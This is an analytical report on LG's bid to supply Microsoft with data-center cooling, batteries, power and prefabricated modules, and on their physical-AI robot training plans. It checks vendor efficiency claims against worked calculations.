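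That agreement may benefit LG's chillers more than its tanks. The two companies plan to develop refrigerants with a global warming potential below 150, meaning that a kilogram would warm the climate less than 150 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. R32, the refrigerant in LG's scroll chiller, has a potential of roughly 700. The companies also want to avoid PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals that regulators are restricting. They plan to develop compressor oils to suit the new refrigerants, which suggests LG expects some of its machines to keep using oil.

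In October, LG signed a memorandum of understanding on immersion cooling with GRC and the builder GS Engineering & Construction (GS E&C). LG will contribute cooling technology and operating data, GS E&C will design a standard building and run a test site, and GRC will supply tanks and controls, according to *LG전자, GS건설·美 GRC와 AIDC 액침냉각 기술 공동개발* (황, 2026). The building's design matters because full tanks are heavy and need pipes and power cables routed differently. The partners still have to prove that the system works reliably in a real data center, so immersion cooling is unlikely to be among the first products LG sells to Microsoft.

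### How much energy would LG's equipment save?

Data-center operators usually measure efficiency by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy used by the whole site divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. A perfect score would be 1.0. If the servers draw 100 megawatts, cooling takes 15, and lighting and electrical losses take 5, the site draws 120 megawatts and its PUE is 1.2.

Lyu Jae-cheol, the head of LG Electronics, argued in a *Forbes* article in October that PUE remains important but is no longer enough to assess AI data centers. 권 (2026) summarizes his reasons in *류재철 LG전자 사장 "AI 데이터센터 경쟁력, 냉각 기술이 좌우*: chips are changing quickly, power and water are scarce, and operators want to spend as much of their electricity as possible on computing.

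Lyu has a point, though LG has a commercial interest in making it. PUE doesn't measure water use, and it doesn't improve when a site pipes its waste heat to nearby homes, for which LG is developing heat pumps. It can even rise when a site becomes more efficient. Server fans count as computing equipment, so if liquid cooling removed 8 megawatts of fans from the example and nothing else changed, the site would use 112 megawatts instead of 120, but its PUE would rise from 1.20 to about 1.22. PUE also doesn't measure how much useful work the servers do. LG promotes software from PADO, a company that came out of its American innovation center. The software shifts power from idle servers to busy ones and, LG says, supports 25 percent more utilization. Most of that gain would not appear in PUE.

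LG says that free cooling with refrigerant uses about 30 percent less energy a year than conventional free cooling with water. The figure comes from LG's own simulation, and 권 does not give the climate or water temperature that LG assumed. Conventional free cooling already uses cold weather, so the saving over a chiller without free cooling could be larger. The 30 percent must refer to the energy used by the cooling equipment, not the whole site, because in the example above, removing all the cooling would save only 12.5 percent of the site's electricity.

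The other claim is about LG's control software, Data Center Cooling Management (DCCM), which monitors the chillers, CDUs and air handlers together, predicts what they will need using a digital twin, and adjusts them automatically. In LG's own test, it used up to 40 percent less energy than the "existing method". That was the best result, and a site that is already well run would have less to gain. LG also says that coordinating the CDUs with its fan walls, large banks of fans that cool the room, raised the load on the CDUs from 65 percent of capacity to as much as 80. If that held for a 2.6-megawatt CDU, the unit could serve nine Vera Rubin racks instead of seven.

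Even if the 40 percent figure is right, the electricity bill would fall only modestly. Cutting 15 megawatts of cooling by 40 percent saves 6 megawatts, which lowers the site's total power use by 5 percent and its PUE to 1.14. The saving is more attractive where the grid can't supply more power, because the operator could run about 5 megawatts more of servers, or 23 more Vera Rubin racks, on the same 120 megawatts.

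No independent test of either claim appears to be public. The most useful evidence would be a year of electricity readings from a working data center, with and without LG's system. Budgeting for either saving would be unwise until someone publishes such readings.

### Where LG would fit in Microsoft's designs

LG's equipment would be of little use in many of Microsoft's older data centers. They draw in outside air and use water only when that air is warmer than about 29 °C, according to Priest and Solomon's *Inside Microsoft’s two-decade push to cut water intensity while scaling for growth* (2026).

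Since August 2024, Microsoft has designed all its new data centers to cool without evaporating water. Builders fill a closed loop once, and the same water circulates between the servers and the chillers. Microsoft's *Sustainable by design* (2024) estimates that this saves more than 125 million liters a year at each data center. The estimate is based on an average of 0.30 liters of water per kilowatt-hour of computing. That implies servers drawing about 48 megawatts around the clock, so a larger site would save more.

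The drawback of cooling without evaporation is that chillers, which use more energy, have to remove more of the heat. Microsoft acknowledges that this raises PUE, but expects to limit the increase by running the water warmer and using "economizing" chillers, which take advantage of cool weather. LG is trying to sell chillers that fit this description well.

Microsoft's largest AI data centers, which it calls Fairwater, use closed-loop cooling. In Wisconsin, hot water from the chiller plant flows through cooling fins along the sides of the building, where 172 fans, each about 6 meters across, cool it before it recirculates. The Atlanta site has a power density of about 140 kilowatts per rack and 1,360 kilowatts per row, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025). Filling its loop took as much water as 20 homes use in a year, and Microsoft expects the water to last at least six years.

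LG's best opportunity is probably to supply chillers. Microsoft's *Datacenter water consumption fact sheet* lists two cooling arrangements for liquid-cooled sites. One uses air-cooled chillers, like LG's oil-free model. The other, used in Wisconsin, combines water-cooled chillers, which LG also makes, with outdoor fans. Microsoft's demand for chillers is large, and it describes its Atlanta chiller plant as one of the biggest in the world.

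LG could also plausibly supply CDUs. Microsoft listed "CDU scaling" among its preparations for Vera Rubin racks in January 2026, so it evidently needs large ones. LG's 1-megawatt unit would be too small for a row in Atlanta, but its 2.6-megawatt unit could cool one with capacity to spare. The larger unit could also cool a row of ten Vera Rubin racks, which would give off up to 2.27 megawatts of heat. However, several approved competitors could do the same, and Microsoft may have its own requirements for pressure, connections and controls that Nvidia's tests don't cover.

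Cold plates would be harder for LG to sell because GB300 racks reach Microsoft with their cooling parts already installed. LG would have to persuade whoever builds the racks to use its plates. Microsoft also has its own radiators for older halls. It monitors each rack's temperature and leaks with its own controllers, so LG's software would mainly manage the chillers, pumps and air handlers.

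## What power equipment and prefabricated data centers does LG want to sell?

LG also hopes to sell Microsoft power equipment and, later, prefabricated data centers. The power equipment it advertises is mostly batteries from LG Energy Solution. LG would probably need partners, such as the LS companies from the Redmond showcase, to supply transformers and switchgear.

### From the grid to the chip

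A data center that uses more than 100 megawatts normally connects to the high-voltage transmission grid. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how power gets from the grid to the chips. A transformer lowers the voltage, typically to 480 volts of alternating current (AC), which reverses direction many times a second. The current passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which contains batteries and converters, and then through distribution panels to the racks. Power supplies in the rack convert it to the one-way direct current (DC) that chips need. Regulators next to the chips then lower the voltage to less than one volt.

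Some energy turns into heat at every step. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, put the losses at 2 to 3 percent in the site's wiring and transformers, 2 to 4 percent in the UPS, 4 to 6 percent in the rack power supplies and 8 to 12 percent in the regulators. Multiplying what is left after each step gives the share that reaches the chips:

best case: 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92 ≈ 0.85

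worst case: 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.94 × 0.88 ≈ 0.77

So a data center loses roughly 15 to 23 percent of this electricity on the way.

Operators can put batteries at three points along the route, and LG Energy Solution has a product for each.

| Battery | Location | Typical power | Main job | LG product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery energy storage system (BESS) | On the site's main supply | Megawatts to hundreds of megawatts | Supports the whole site for minutes or hours | JF2 AC Link |
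| UPS | Between the transformer and the racks | Hundreds of kilowatts to megawatts | Runs the servers until generators start | JP5 and JP6 batteries |
| Battery backup unit (BBU) | Inside the rack | Kilowatts to tens of kilowatts | Covers very short interruptions | 2170 cells |

### When the grid fails

When the grid voltage drops, the UPS switches to its batteries in less than a fiftieth of a second. In an older data center, the batteries usually have to last only a few seconds, until generators take over. A BBU protects the servers in its own rack, even if the fault is between the UPS and the rack.

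A BESS can supply the whole site, including the cooling. One JF2 AC Link block delivers up to 2.5 megawatts and stores 5.1 megawatt-hours, so it could run 11 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks for about two hours, or somewhat less if it also powered their cooling. A suitable BESS can also restart a site that has lost all power (a black start).

But backup systems can cause trouble for the rest of the grid. On 22 July 2026, a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia caused a voltage dip, and many data centers switched to backup power at almost the same time. Mughees and colleagues estimate that the grid lost about 3.9 gigawatts of demand, compared with 1.5 gigawatts in a similar event in July 2024. Power stations were then producing more than their customers were using, so the grid's frequency rose.

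A BESS or a newer type of UPS can prevent much of this by "riding through" the dip. It stays connected, makes up for the missing power and then lets the site's demand on the grid return gradually.

### When a training run swings

Training a large AI model can disturb the grid even when nothing has failed. Thousands of GPUs calculate together, then pause together to exchange results or save their progress. Mughees and colleagues report that a site's power draw can fall from nearly full to 20 or 25 percent within seconds and recover just as fast.

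A battery can smooth these swings by charging when the GPUs pause and discharging when they resume. Suppose a cluster drops from 100 megawatts to 25 almost instantly, and the grid operator wants the change spread evenly over 30 seconds. The battery must take in 75 megawatts at first and steadily less after that:

½ × 75 megawatts × 30 seconds = 1,125 megajoules ≈ 0.3 megawatt-hours

One JF2 AC Link block could store that much energy many times over, but it can take in only 2.5 megawatts, so the site would need 30 blocks to handle the first moment. Together they would store 153 megawatt-hours, nearly 500 times what is needed. Buying a BESS just for smoothing would therefore be wasteful, though it could make sense if the same batteries also provide backup power.

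Two papers describe alternatives to LG's batteries for smoothing power swings during AI training. *EasyRider* (2026) describes a prototype rack power supply with its own energy storage, which spread an 80 percent drop in power over 30 seconds or more. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports a software solution that gives the GPUs filler work during pauses in training. It removed the power swings on a very large cluster without batteries, but the filler work used extra electricity.

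Nvidia is also reducing power swings in its chips and racks. In Nvidia's *Designing Production-Ready Battery Energy Storage Systems for AI Factories*, the BESS absorbs the swings that remain. Controlling a BESS well enough to do this is still an open challenge, according to *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026).

### LG's batteries and Nvidia's approval

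The JF2 AC Link uses lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells. LFP stores less energy per kilogram than the nickel-based chemistries common in electric cars, but it is safer and lasts for more charging cycles. The extra weight matters little in a stationary battery. LG Energy Solution (2026) also uses LFP in its JP6 UPS battery, which it showed in Munich in June. For BBUs, it offers cylindrical 2170 cells, which are 21 millimeters wide and 70 millimeters long.

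LG described its smaller batteries, the UPS and BBU products, as "new segments" in its plans for 2026. It expected most of its storage orders to come from utilities and developers in North America.

On 22 September, LG Energy Solution said that the JF2 AC Link had met Nvidia's DSX Ready requirements. The other two suppliers on the first list were Hitachi Energy and Tesla (Colthorpe, 2026, *Nvidia selects three BESS solutions for new AI facilities qualification programme*). LG was the only Korean battery maker among them, according to 김 (2026, *LG에너지솔루션, 엔비디아 'DSX 레디'에 BESS 기업으로 선정*).

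Nvidia's *BESS Self-Qualification Guidelines* (2026) sets out 12 tests for battery systems, including fast changes in load, voltage dips, running without the grid and black starts. One test checks that the battery doesn't slowly drain or fill up while doing several jobs at once, and a supplier can't pass it by fitting a bigger battery. Suppliers must also show that they could increase production tenfold within 24 months.

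However, the suppliers run the tests themselves and send the data to Nvidia for review. Nvidia leaves fire safety to regulators and doesn't assess the choice of cell chemistry. It also warns that an approved battery storage system may still not keep a particular site stable. Approval should therefore get LG onto more shortlists, but Microsoft would still have to study each site.

LG's head start may also be short. ESS News reported in June that two more competitors, Siemens and Fluence, had completed an Nvidia battery framework (*Siemens and Fluence complete NVIDIA battery framework for AI data centers*, 2026).

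### Fifty gigawatt-hours

LG Energy Solution plans to be able to make more than 50 gigawatt-hours of storage batteries a year in North America by the end of 2026. *전기차서 은퇴한 배터리, 데이터센터로…LG엔솔 美 ESS 영토 확장* (황, 2026) lists five production sites in Holland and Lansing, Michigan, and in Ohio, Tennessee and Ontario, Canada. One of the Michigan factories had begun making storage cells by August, according to *LG Energy Solution begins LFP and NMC BESS and EV cell production* (Bonner, 2026).

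LG's planned capacity of 50 gigawatt-hours would be enough for about 9,800 JF2 AC Link blocks. The United States installed a record 18.9 gigawatt-hours of battery storage in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, LG's planned capacity would equal about two-thirds of a year's installations.

Much of the output already has buyers. LG Energy Solution had orders for about 140 gigawatt-hours at the end of 2025, mainly in North America, which is nearly three years of production at 50 gigawatt-hours a year. A big new customer might have to wait unless existing customers postpone deliveries. But American buyers of LG's locally made batteries can qualify for tax credits.

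LG Energy Solution will supply batteries for a Google solar project in Arkansas, starting with about 2 gigawatt-hours of storage, according to industry sources cited in The Investor's *North America-made ESS system underscores Korean battery maker's growing role*. *LG엔솔 "BTM ESS, AI 데이터센터 투자와 연계해 수요 크게 확대"* (황, 2026) reports that in July the company was also discussing direct supplies for data-center sites with some large technology firms. The article does not name the firms, so it is unclear whether Microsoft is among them.

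### Does direct current cut losses from 25 to 10 percent?

Batteries and chips both use DC, but most data centers distribute AC. A conventional UPS therefore turns AC into DC and back into AC, and the rack power supply turns it into DC again. Converting the grid's power to DC once, where it enters the building, could eliminate some of these steps.

Higher voltage also reduces the heat lost in wiring. The current a rack needs is its power divided by the voltage. A 227-kilowatt Vera Rubin rack would need about 4,700 amperes at 48 volts, a common voltage inside racks, but only about 280 at 800 volts. Heat loss in a wire rises with the square of the current, so the same wire would lose about 1/280 as much heat. In practice, designers would use thinner wires to save copper, so the reduction would be smaller.

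Nvidia introduced an 800-volt DC design in 2025, and LG Energy Solution plans to work with Nvidia on storage for such systems. But AC remains dominant, according to *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (2026), which lists grounding and fault protection among the problems engineers still face.

LG Electronics said in October 2025 that conventional AC conversion can cause "around 25 percent heat loss" and that its DC grid reduces this to about 10 percent by letting chillers run directly on DC power. The company gave no test results and did not say which equipment the percentages cover.

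If LG meant the whole route from the grid to the chip, its 25 percent loss is slightly above the worst case of 23 percent, but possible for an old or badly designed site. The 10 percent loss is much harder to believe, because the regulators next to the chips lose 8 to 12 percent by themselves, and a DC grid in the building doesn't remove them. Even with the best regulators, everything else would have to lose no more than about 2 percent to keep the total at 10 percent.

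The mention of chillers suggests that LG meant cooling equipment. A chiller with a variable-speed motor first turns AC into DC, so a DC supply would let it skip that conversion. But a UPS converts power twice and loses only 2 to 4 percent in total. Skipping one conversion should therefore save one or two percentage points, perhaps a little more if the chiller's electronics are less efficient, but not 15.

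*Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that an 800-volt DC system improves overall efficiency by up to 5 percent. That figure may come from Nvidia, which has an interest in promoting the design, but it is only a third of the improvement LG advertises. A buyer should treat 5 percent as the upper limit until LG publishes measurements.

Even if LG's claim is true for chillers, the site would save little electricity overall. At a 120-megawatt site, cooling that used 15 megawatts would use 12.5 instead, saving about 2 percent of the site's electricity.

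### How prefabrication saves time

Builders of a conventional data center prepare the ground, put up the building and then install pipes, cables and machines inside it. With prefabrication, a factory builds and tests modules containing much of that equipment while crews prepare the site. The crews must still lay foundations, bring in power and water, connect the modules and test the complete system.

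The time saved comes mainly from doing the factory work and the site work in parallel. The months in this example are invented:

| Work | Conventional | Prefabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Ground and foundations | Months 1–6 | Months 1–6 |
| Building and equipment | Months 7–16, on site | Months 1–8, in the factory |
| Delivery and connection | Included above | Months 9–10 |
| Testing | Months 17–20 | Months 11–12 |
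| **Ready** | **End of month 20** | **End of month 12** |

The prefabricated version takes 40 percent less time. Testing is shorter because the factory has already found some of the faults.

Nam writes that prefabricated data centers "are known to cut setup time by nearly half" but names no study or project. The example shows that such a saving is possible, but that it depends on the starting point. If design and permits took 18 months before construction, the total would fall from 38 months to 30, or 21 percent. A convincing test would compare a finished prefabricated project with a similar conventional one, timed from the same starting point. Until LG can show a customer such a comparison, "nearly half" is best read as a good result for the construction stage alone.

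### LG's modules

LG CNS offers the most complete product, a "prefabricated modular data center" that combines GPUs, servers, power equipment and cooling in standard modules. It presented the product in Singapore in September 2026, according to 황. A year earlier, LG CNS had a container-sized data center provisionally named "AI Box". The new product may have developed from it, but LG hasn't said so.

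LG Electronics introduced a smaller module, Hydronic Modular, at the same fair on 29 September. It is a standard shipping container with pumps, valves, pipes and emergency buffer tanks already installed. Crews connect it to a chiller on site, which saves much of the usual welding and assembly (Lim, 2026, *LG targets AI data centers with modular cooling*). An operator can add containers as it adds servers, so it doesn't have to pay for all the cooling at the start.

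The buffer tanks store cold water to cool the servers after a power failure. Batteries can keep the servers running, and giving off heat, while the chillers are still restarting. At 2.5 megawatts of heat, a 10,000-liter tank would last nearly three minutes if the water warms by 10 °C.

Flex, a large contract manufacturer that also makes data-center hardware, would help LG with power equipment. The two companies signed a memorandum of understanding in November 2025 to develop modular cooling, according to LG Electronics' *LG Partners With Flex To Expand Global Gigawatt Data Center Business* (2025). LG would contribute chillers, air handlers and coolant distribution units, and Flex would add its own liquid cooling, power products and IT equipment.

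The MOU gives LG access to products it lacks and to a manufacturer that already builds for data centers. But the joint products would be part of Flex's platform, so Flex might deal with the customer, with LG as one of Flex's suppliers. LG wants a larger role than that with Microsoft.

### What modules can't fix

A module has to travel by road, which limits its width. A standard shipping container is about 2.4 meters wide, so a row of racks about 1.2 meters deep takes up half the width and leaves little room to work on both sides. Manufacturers can build wider modules, but these may need special transport permits and escorts, which add cost.

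Standard designs can also become outdated quickly. A module with 1.5 megawatts of power and cooling could run 11 of Nvidia's GB300 racks but only six of the newer Vera Rubin racks, so almost half its rack spaces would be empty after one change of chips. A move to 800-volt DC would also make some of the electrical equipment obsolete. LG Electronics' pump container is less likely to become outdated because it only moves water, whatever chips are in the racks. It would also be easier to fit into Microsoft's very large buildings than a complete modular data center.

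The grid is the most serious limit. Mughees and colleagues cite seven to ten years to plan, permit and build conventional transmission lines. If the data center in the timeline had to wait until month 30 for electricity, the prefabricated version would stand idle for 18 months and open no earlier than the conventional one.

When a data center's opening is delayed by its grid connection, batteries may help more than prefabricated modules. Nvidia notes that many utilities and grid operators offer faster connections to sites that can reduce their demand when the grid is short of power. With 48 JF2 AC Link blocks, a 120-megawatt data center could stop drawing from the grid for about two hours without shutting down any servers. That wouldn't cover a shortage lasting all day, and the utility would have to agree to the arrangement.

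## What does the physical AI part involve?

Nam reported that LG plans to train physical AI models for manufacturing, logistics and mobility on Microsoft's cloud, and that the two companies plan to build a data flywheel.

The announcement gives few details, but both companies have published more about their robotics work elsewhere. LG has a large new site for training robots and an agreement with Nvidia that is much more specific than the one with Microsoft. Microsoft has software for nearly every step of the flywheel, most of it built around Nvidia's tools.

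### One turn of the flywheel

Suppose LG wants a robot arm to plug a cable into a washing machine's control board. Cables bend differently each time, so the arm can't repeat one fixed movement. LG has not said that it will automate this job.

People first show the robot what to do. An operator wearing a headset and gloves moves the robot's arm remotely while a computer records camera images, joint positions and the forces on the gripper. Nvidia offers software called Isaac Teleop for this. Each recording, from picking up the connector to clicking it into place, is called a demonstration.

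Engineers then clean and label the recordings. They throw out any with a blocked camera or badly synchronized sensors. In the rest, they mark when the gripper took hold and whether the connector went all the way in. Failed attempts can be useful too if they are labeled as failures.

Real demonstrations are slow to collect, so engineers build a copy of the workstation in a simulator and vary the lighting, the position of the board and the stiffness of the cable. Nvidia's Isaac Sim runs the simulation, and its Cosmos models can turn the results into many additional realistic-looking scenes, according to Nvidia's guide to running both on Microsoft's cloud. But simulators only approximate friction and bending, so engineers still need real recordings to train the model.

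Training takes place in the cloud. In imitation learning, the model uses images and sensor readings from a demonstration to predict the operator's next movement. The training program repeatedly compares the prediction with what the operator did and adjusts the model to reduce the error. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task in the simulator and receives a reward when the connector goes in. Both methods need many GPUs for a limited time, which is a good reason to rent them.

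The new model then has to pass tests, first on recordings not used in training, then in simulation, and finally on a real robot arm with nobody within reach. If it passes, engineers install it on a computer in or near the robot.

The last step uses the robot's failures to retrain the model. When a connector jams, the robot saves the recording and a person guides the arm through the correct movement. Both go into the training set, and connectors should jam less often with the next version of the model.

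In January 2026 Microsoft introduced Rho-alpha, a model that controls two robot arms from written instructions. In a video in Microsoft's *Advancing AI for the physical world*, one arm struggles with much the same task, pushing a plug into a power strip, until a person helps. The task is hard partly because the gripper often hides the point of contact from the cameras. TechTalks' *Microsoft's new Rho-alpha model brings tactile sensing to robotics* (2026) notes that similar models tend to struggle with precise work when their view is blocked. Rho-alpha therefore also uses touch sensors.

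### Where the flywheel can get stuck

A model that works in one factory may fail in another that has different lighting, a board mounted at another angle or connectors from another supplier. LG would need recordings from each kind of site, and probably some extra training at each new site.

Rare faults are also a problem. If the arm inserts 2,000 connectors a day and one in 10,000 has a bent pin, a bent pin will turn up about once every five days, and recording 50 of them would take about 250 working days. Ten identical workstations that share their data could do it in 25, so a large manufacturer has an advantage. Simulation also helps. Nvidia's *Into the Omniverse* describes a "data factory blueprint", a ready-made design for software that produces varied and unusual cases from a small amount of real data. But engineers can deliberately simulate a fault only if they know about it.

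The model that controls the arm also has to run close by, because instructions from the cloud can arrive too late. If a gripper moves at 5 centimeters a second and each instruction takes a tenth of a second to arrive, the gripper travels 5 millimeters before it can correct a mistake, which is enough to miss or damage a small connector. The cloud is better suited to training the model.

Safety tests can slow every update. If a robot makes *n* attempts without a failure, a common statistical rule gives 95 percent confidence in this limit:

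true failure rate < 3 ÷ *n*

The arm needs 3,000 successful attempts in a row to show that fewer than one insertion in 1,000 fails. At ten seconds each, that takes a little over eight hours. It would need 3 million attempts without a dangerous movement, or almost a year of testing, to show that such movements happen less than once in a million attempts. LG can't do that for every new version, so it would have to rely on safeguards that don't depend on the model, such as speed and force limits and an emergency stop.

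### Do robots improve with more data?

They do, but the kind of data matters a lot. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 demonstrations of everyday tasks, such as pouring water, in many places and with many objects. They trained models on different amounts of the data and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots.

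The robots got better at working in unfamiliar places as the researchers added more places and objects to the training data. The improvement roughly followed a power law, so each doubling removed about the same proportion of the remaining error. Extra demonstrations in the same place with the same object soon made little difference. Four people collected a varied set of demonstrations in one afternoon, and the models trained on it for two tasks succeeded about 90 percent of the time in new places with new objects.

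For LG, this suggests that a few robots in each of a dozen factories could be more useful than hundreds of robots in one building. It also shows that robots still need to become much more reliable, because a 90 percent success rate would mean 200 failures a day at the connector workstation.

Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, studied how robots can learn on the job in *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025). A VLA, or vision-language-action model, turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The company first trained one on demonstrations. It then had robots fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso while people stepped in to correct some of the mistakes. A second model estimated which actions had brought the robot closer to finishing the task, and the company trained the main model to favor those actions. On some of the hardest tasks, the robots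 did more than twice as much work in the same time and failed about half as often.

This is good evidence that a data flywheel can work, though the company tested its own method on only a few tasks. It is less clear how long the improvement would continue. If each turn of the loop halved the failures, a robot that failed 10 percent of the time would need seven turns to get below 0.1 percent. The later turns would be harder, because a robot that rarely fails produces few failures to learn from.

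### LG's data factory

LG Electronics has built what it calls a data factory, where robots practice tasks to produce training data. It occupies four floors and 10,000 square meters of a research campus in southern Seoul. In one area, a copy of a home, robots practice cleaning. In another, modeled on LG's washing machine plant in Tennessee, they move, stack and assemble parts. Other areas, run with LG CNS and the components maker LG Innotek, are for warehouse work and for training robotic hands, according to LG Electronics.

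The site was partly running by early November 2026, and LG and South Korea's industry ministry held an opening ceremony on 3 December. LG planned to have several hundred robots there by the end of the year.

It also expected to have 100,000 hours of training data by then and plans to reach about 500,000 by the end of 2027, according to *LG전자, '로봇 두뇌' 키우는 데이터팩토리 본격 가동⋯내년 50만시간 확보* (황, 2026). The increase looks achievable. If 200 robots each recorded for 2,000 hours in a year, about a full-time employee's working year, they would produce the extra 400,000 hours without any simulation.

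But these totals include simulated data, and LG has not said how much. That makes them hard to interpret, because a company with enough GPUs can generate almost unlimited simulated hours. 황 suggests that a better measure is how accurately and reliably the trained robots work at real sites.

LG also has data from its ordinary factories. In June, Lyu Jae-cheol, the head of LG Electronics, said that its 31 factories in 14 countries had accumulated 770 terabytes of manufacturing data in ten years. Seo (2026), in *LG Electronics CEO says physical AI collaboration with Nvidia taking shape*, compares this to about 197,000 high-definition films. It sounds like a lot, but it works out at fewer than two films per factory per day:

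197,000 ÷ 31 ÷ 3,650 ≈ 1.7

So LG can't have been keeping continuous video from many cameras. The archive probably consists mostly of machine readings, inspection results and production records. These would help a model predict when a machine will break or why a batch is faulty, but a robot arm could learn little from them about handling a cable. This may be why LG needed a data factory. The flywheel with Microsoft could therefore begin with models for running factories, for which LG already has data, before moving on to robots.

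### Who may use the data?

LG will share part of the data factory's output. Under the project it opened with the ministry in December, start-ups and universities will help record 60,000 hours of robot movements, which will be free to use, according to 안 (2026), in *"로봇 상용화 지원사격"…LG전자 6만시간 개방·정부 전주기 전략 시동*. The recordings will cover 30 standard processes in nine industries, and the partners aim to finish by 2030. 吳 (2026), in *韓國攜手 LG 電子建資料工廠 拚 2030 年產出 6 萬小時機器人動作數據*, reports that the data will be free for members of the robotics group in the M.AX Alliance, which promotes AI in Korean manufacturing.

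The ministry also wants to set standards for the format and quality of robot data by March 2027 and to add ten data factories for particular industries starting that year. Common standards would help LG combine its recordings with other companies' data. 류 (2026) reported in October, in *LG전자 양재 데이터팩토리, 산-학-연에 개방한다*, that LG plans to record humanoid robots from other Korean makers, which will already give it some of that data.

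The shared 60,000 hours would equal only 12 percent of the 500,000 that LG wants by the end of 2027. LG is also considering selling data, but is prioritizing its own robots for now.

It is much less clear what Microsoft could do with data from the joint flywheel. A contract would have to settle whether Microsoft may use LG's recordings to improve its own robot models, and whether LG may move the data and the trained models to another cloud. LG's affiliates are separate companies, so one may also need permission to use data from another or from another's customers.

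The recordings could be sensitive because they might show how fast a production line runs, how many products are faulty and how individual employees work. LG intends to turn its skilled workers' know-how into training data, according to *엔비디아 매디슨 황, LG '로봇 훈련소' 찾았다…클로이드 12년치 데이터 학습* (권, 2026), so those workers have an interest in what happens to that data.

Microsoft and Nvidia are extending "confidential computing" to large AI systems, according to *NVIDIA and Microsoft Expand Accelerated Computing From Azure to Windows PCs* (Salvator, 2026). This technology protects data even while a computer is processing it, so it could keep outsiders from seeing LG's data, but it wouldn't settle who owns a model trained on that data.

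### CLOiD, actuators and a walking robot

CLOiD, LG's wheeled household robot, does much of the practice in the data factory. LG also plans to test it on the real washing machine line in Tennessee, which would help show whether skills from the Seoul copy carry over. No results from such a test appear to be public.

The humanoid that LG hopes to unveil in early 2027 will walk on two legs. LG Electronics will make the actuators that move its joints, LG Innotek will make the sensors, and LG Energy Solution will make the batteries.

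The actuators could become a separate business. LG Electronics built a pilot production line for them in the southern city of Changwon in the first half of 2026, then spent the second half automating it and improving quality. It was still looking for customers in late October, according to 박 (2026), in *LG전자 김창태 CFO "AI 냉각 수주 3조 돌파…로봇부품 선점"*. LG hopes to enter the market early enough for its parts to become an industry standard. It could then make money from humanoids even if other companies build the best ones.

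LG does not expect large sales soon. It thinks the market for humanoids will open up in earnest around 2030 and wants to establish itself in factories and warehouses first, according to 이 (2026), *LG전자 "로봇 사업, 엔비디아와 50만시간 데이터 확보할 것"*. So the walking robot will probably be more of a demonstration than a product when it appears.

### What LG agreed with Nvidia

LG's robots depend much more visibly on Nvidia than on Microsoft. On 8 June 2026, Koo and Jensen Huang met in Seoul and agreed to expand their companies' cooperation. *LG-엔비디아, 모빌리티-인프라-피지컬 AI 협력 확대…'M.A.P' 미래지도 그린다* (류, 2026) reported that the companies planned to jointly develop a reference robot, a design that other developers can build on.

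Madison Huang, a senior director at Nvidia, said LG could train and test its home robots in Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab, Nvidia's simulation and robot-learning software, and use Cosmos to generate data. She said LG CNS was adding Nvidia's tools to PhysicalWorks, its platform for industrial robots. But LG was only "exploring" the use of GR00T, Nvidia's AI model for robots.

Under the MOU of 13 August, LG's walking robot will use Nvidia's GR00T, Jetson Thor computer and Halos safety system, Nam reported. LG also plans to build its car computing platform around DRIVE Hyperion, Nvidia's self-driving technology.

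The August agreement also covers computing, the part most similar to the plan with Microsoft. LG wants to set up a test site with Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks in the first half of 2027 and build an 80-megawatt AI data center in Cheonan, south of Seoul, in the first half of 2028. It would use the Cheonan site partly to develop its own robot model. If cooling and other equipment took a sixth of the electricity, the rest could power about 290 Vera Rubin racks, with more than 20,000 GPUs. With that much computing of its own, LG would have less reason to rent from Microsoft.

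LG is developing its own robot model alongside Nvidia's GR00T, which gives it some independence from Nvidia. But Nvidia's simulators, robot computers and data tools would still be hard to replace.

### Microsoft's robotics products

Microsoft's *Physical AI Toolchain* closely matches the data flywheel. It is free, open-source software that links Microsoft's Azure cloud with Nvidia's robotics tools. It records demonstrations on a small Nvidia computer at the robot, uploads them and checks their quality. It then trains a model on Azure, tests it against old recordings and in simulation, and sends the approved version back to the robot. It can also support factories with no internet connection.

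An engineer can hand much of this to AI agents. In one of Microsoft's examples, the agents are told to collect 50 demonstrations of a sorting task and train a model on them. The agents ask for human approval before they put a model into production or delete data, and the software keeps earlier versions. These precautions are sensible for a factory, where a bad update could stop the production line.

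Microsoft also sells software for industrial data. Azure IoT Operations gathers readings from machines, and Microsoft Fabric stores and analyzes data from across a company. In March 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced closer links between Fabric and Omniverse, Nvidia's software for digital twins, so that a virtual factory can reflect what is happening in the real one. GamesBeat's *Nvidia announces open physical AI data factory blueprint for robots and more* lists FieldAI, Hexagon Robotics, Linker Vision and Teradyne Robotics among the first companies to test the toolchain on Azure.

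Rho-alpha is at an earlier stage. Microsoft trained it on real demonstrations, simulated tasks and a large collection of questions about images, but gave no success rates in its announcement. In January, the company said it was "working toward" a model that would keep improving from human corrections on the job. Microsoft's later product page, *Rho-Alpha*, says the model already does this without a separate round of training. Microsoft may have added the feature in between, but it still describes Rho-alpha as an early-access research model.

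LG should be careful with that feature in any case, because if a model changes while it works, its earlier safety tests were run on a slightly different model.

### What would Microsoft add?

The table compares what the two partners offer LG.

| Layer | Nvidia | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | GPUs for training, Jetson Thor for robots | Access to Nvidia GPUs through Azure |
| Simulation | Isaac Sim, Isaac Lab, Omniverse | Runs Nvidia's simulators on Azure and links them to factory data |
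| Robot models | GR00T, which LG has chosen for its walking robot | Rho-alpha, a research model |
| Cloud | Helps LG to build its own AI data centers | Azure |
| Data | Isaac Teleop to record it, Cosmos to multiply it | Azure IoT Operations to collect it, Fabric to organize it |

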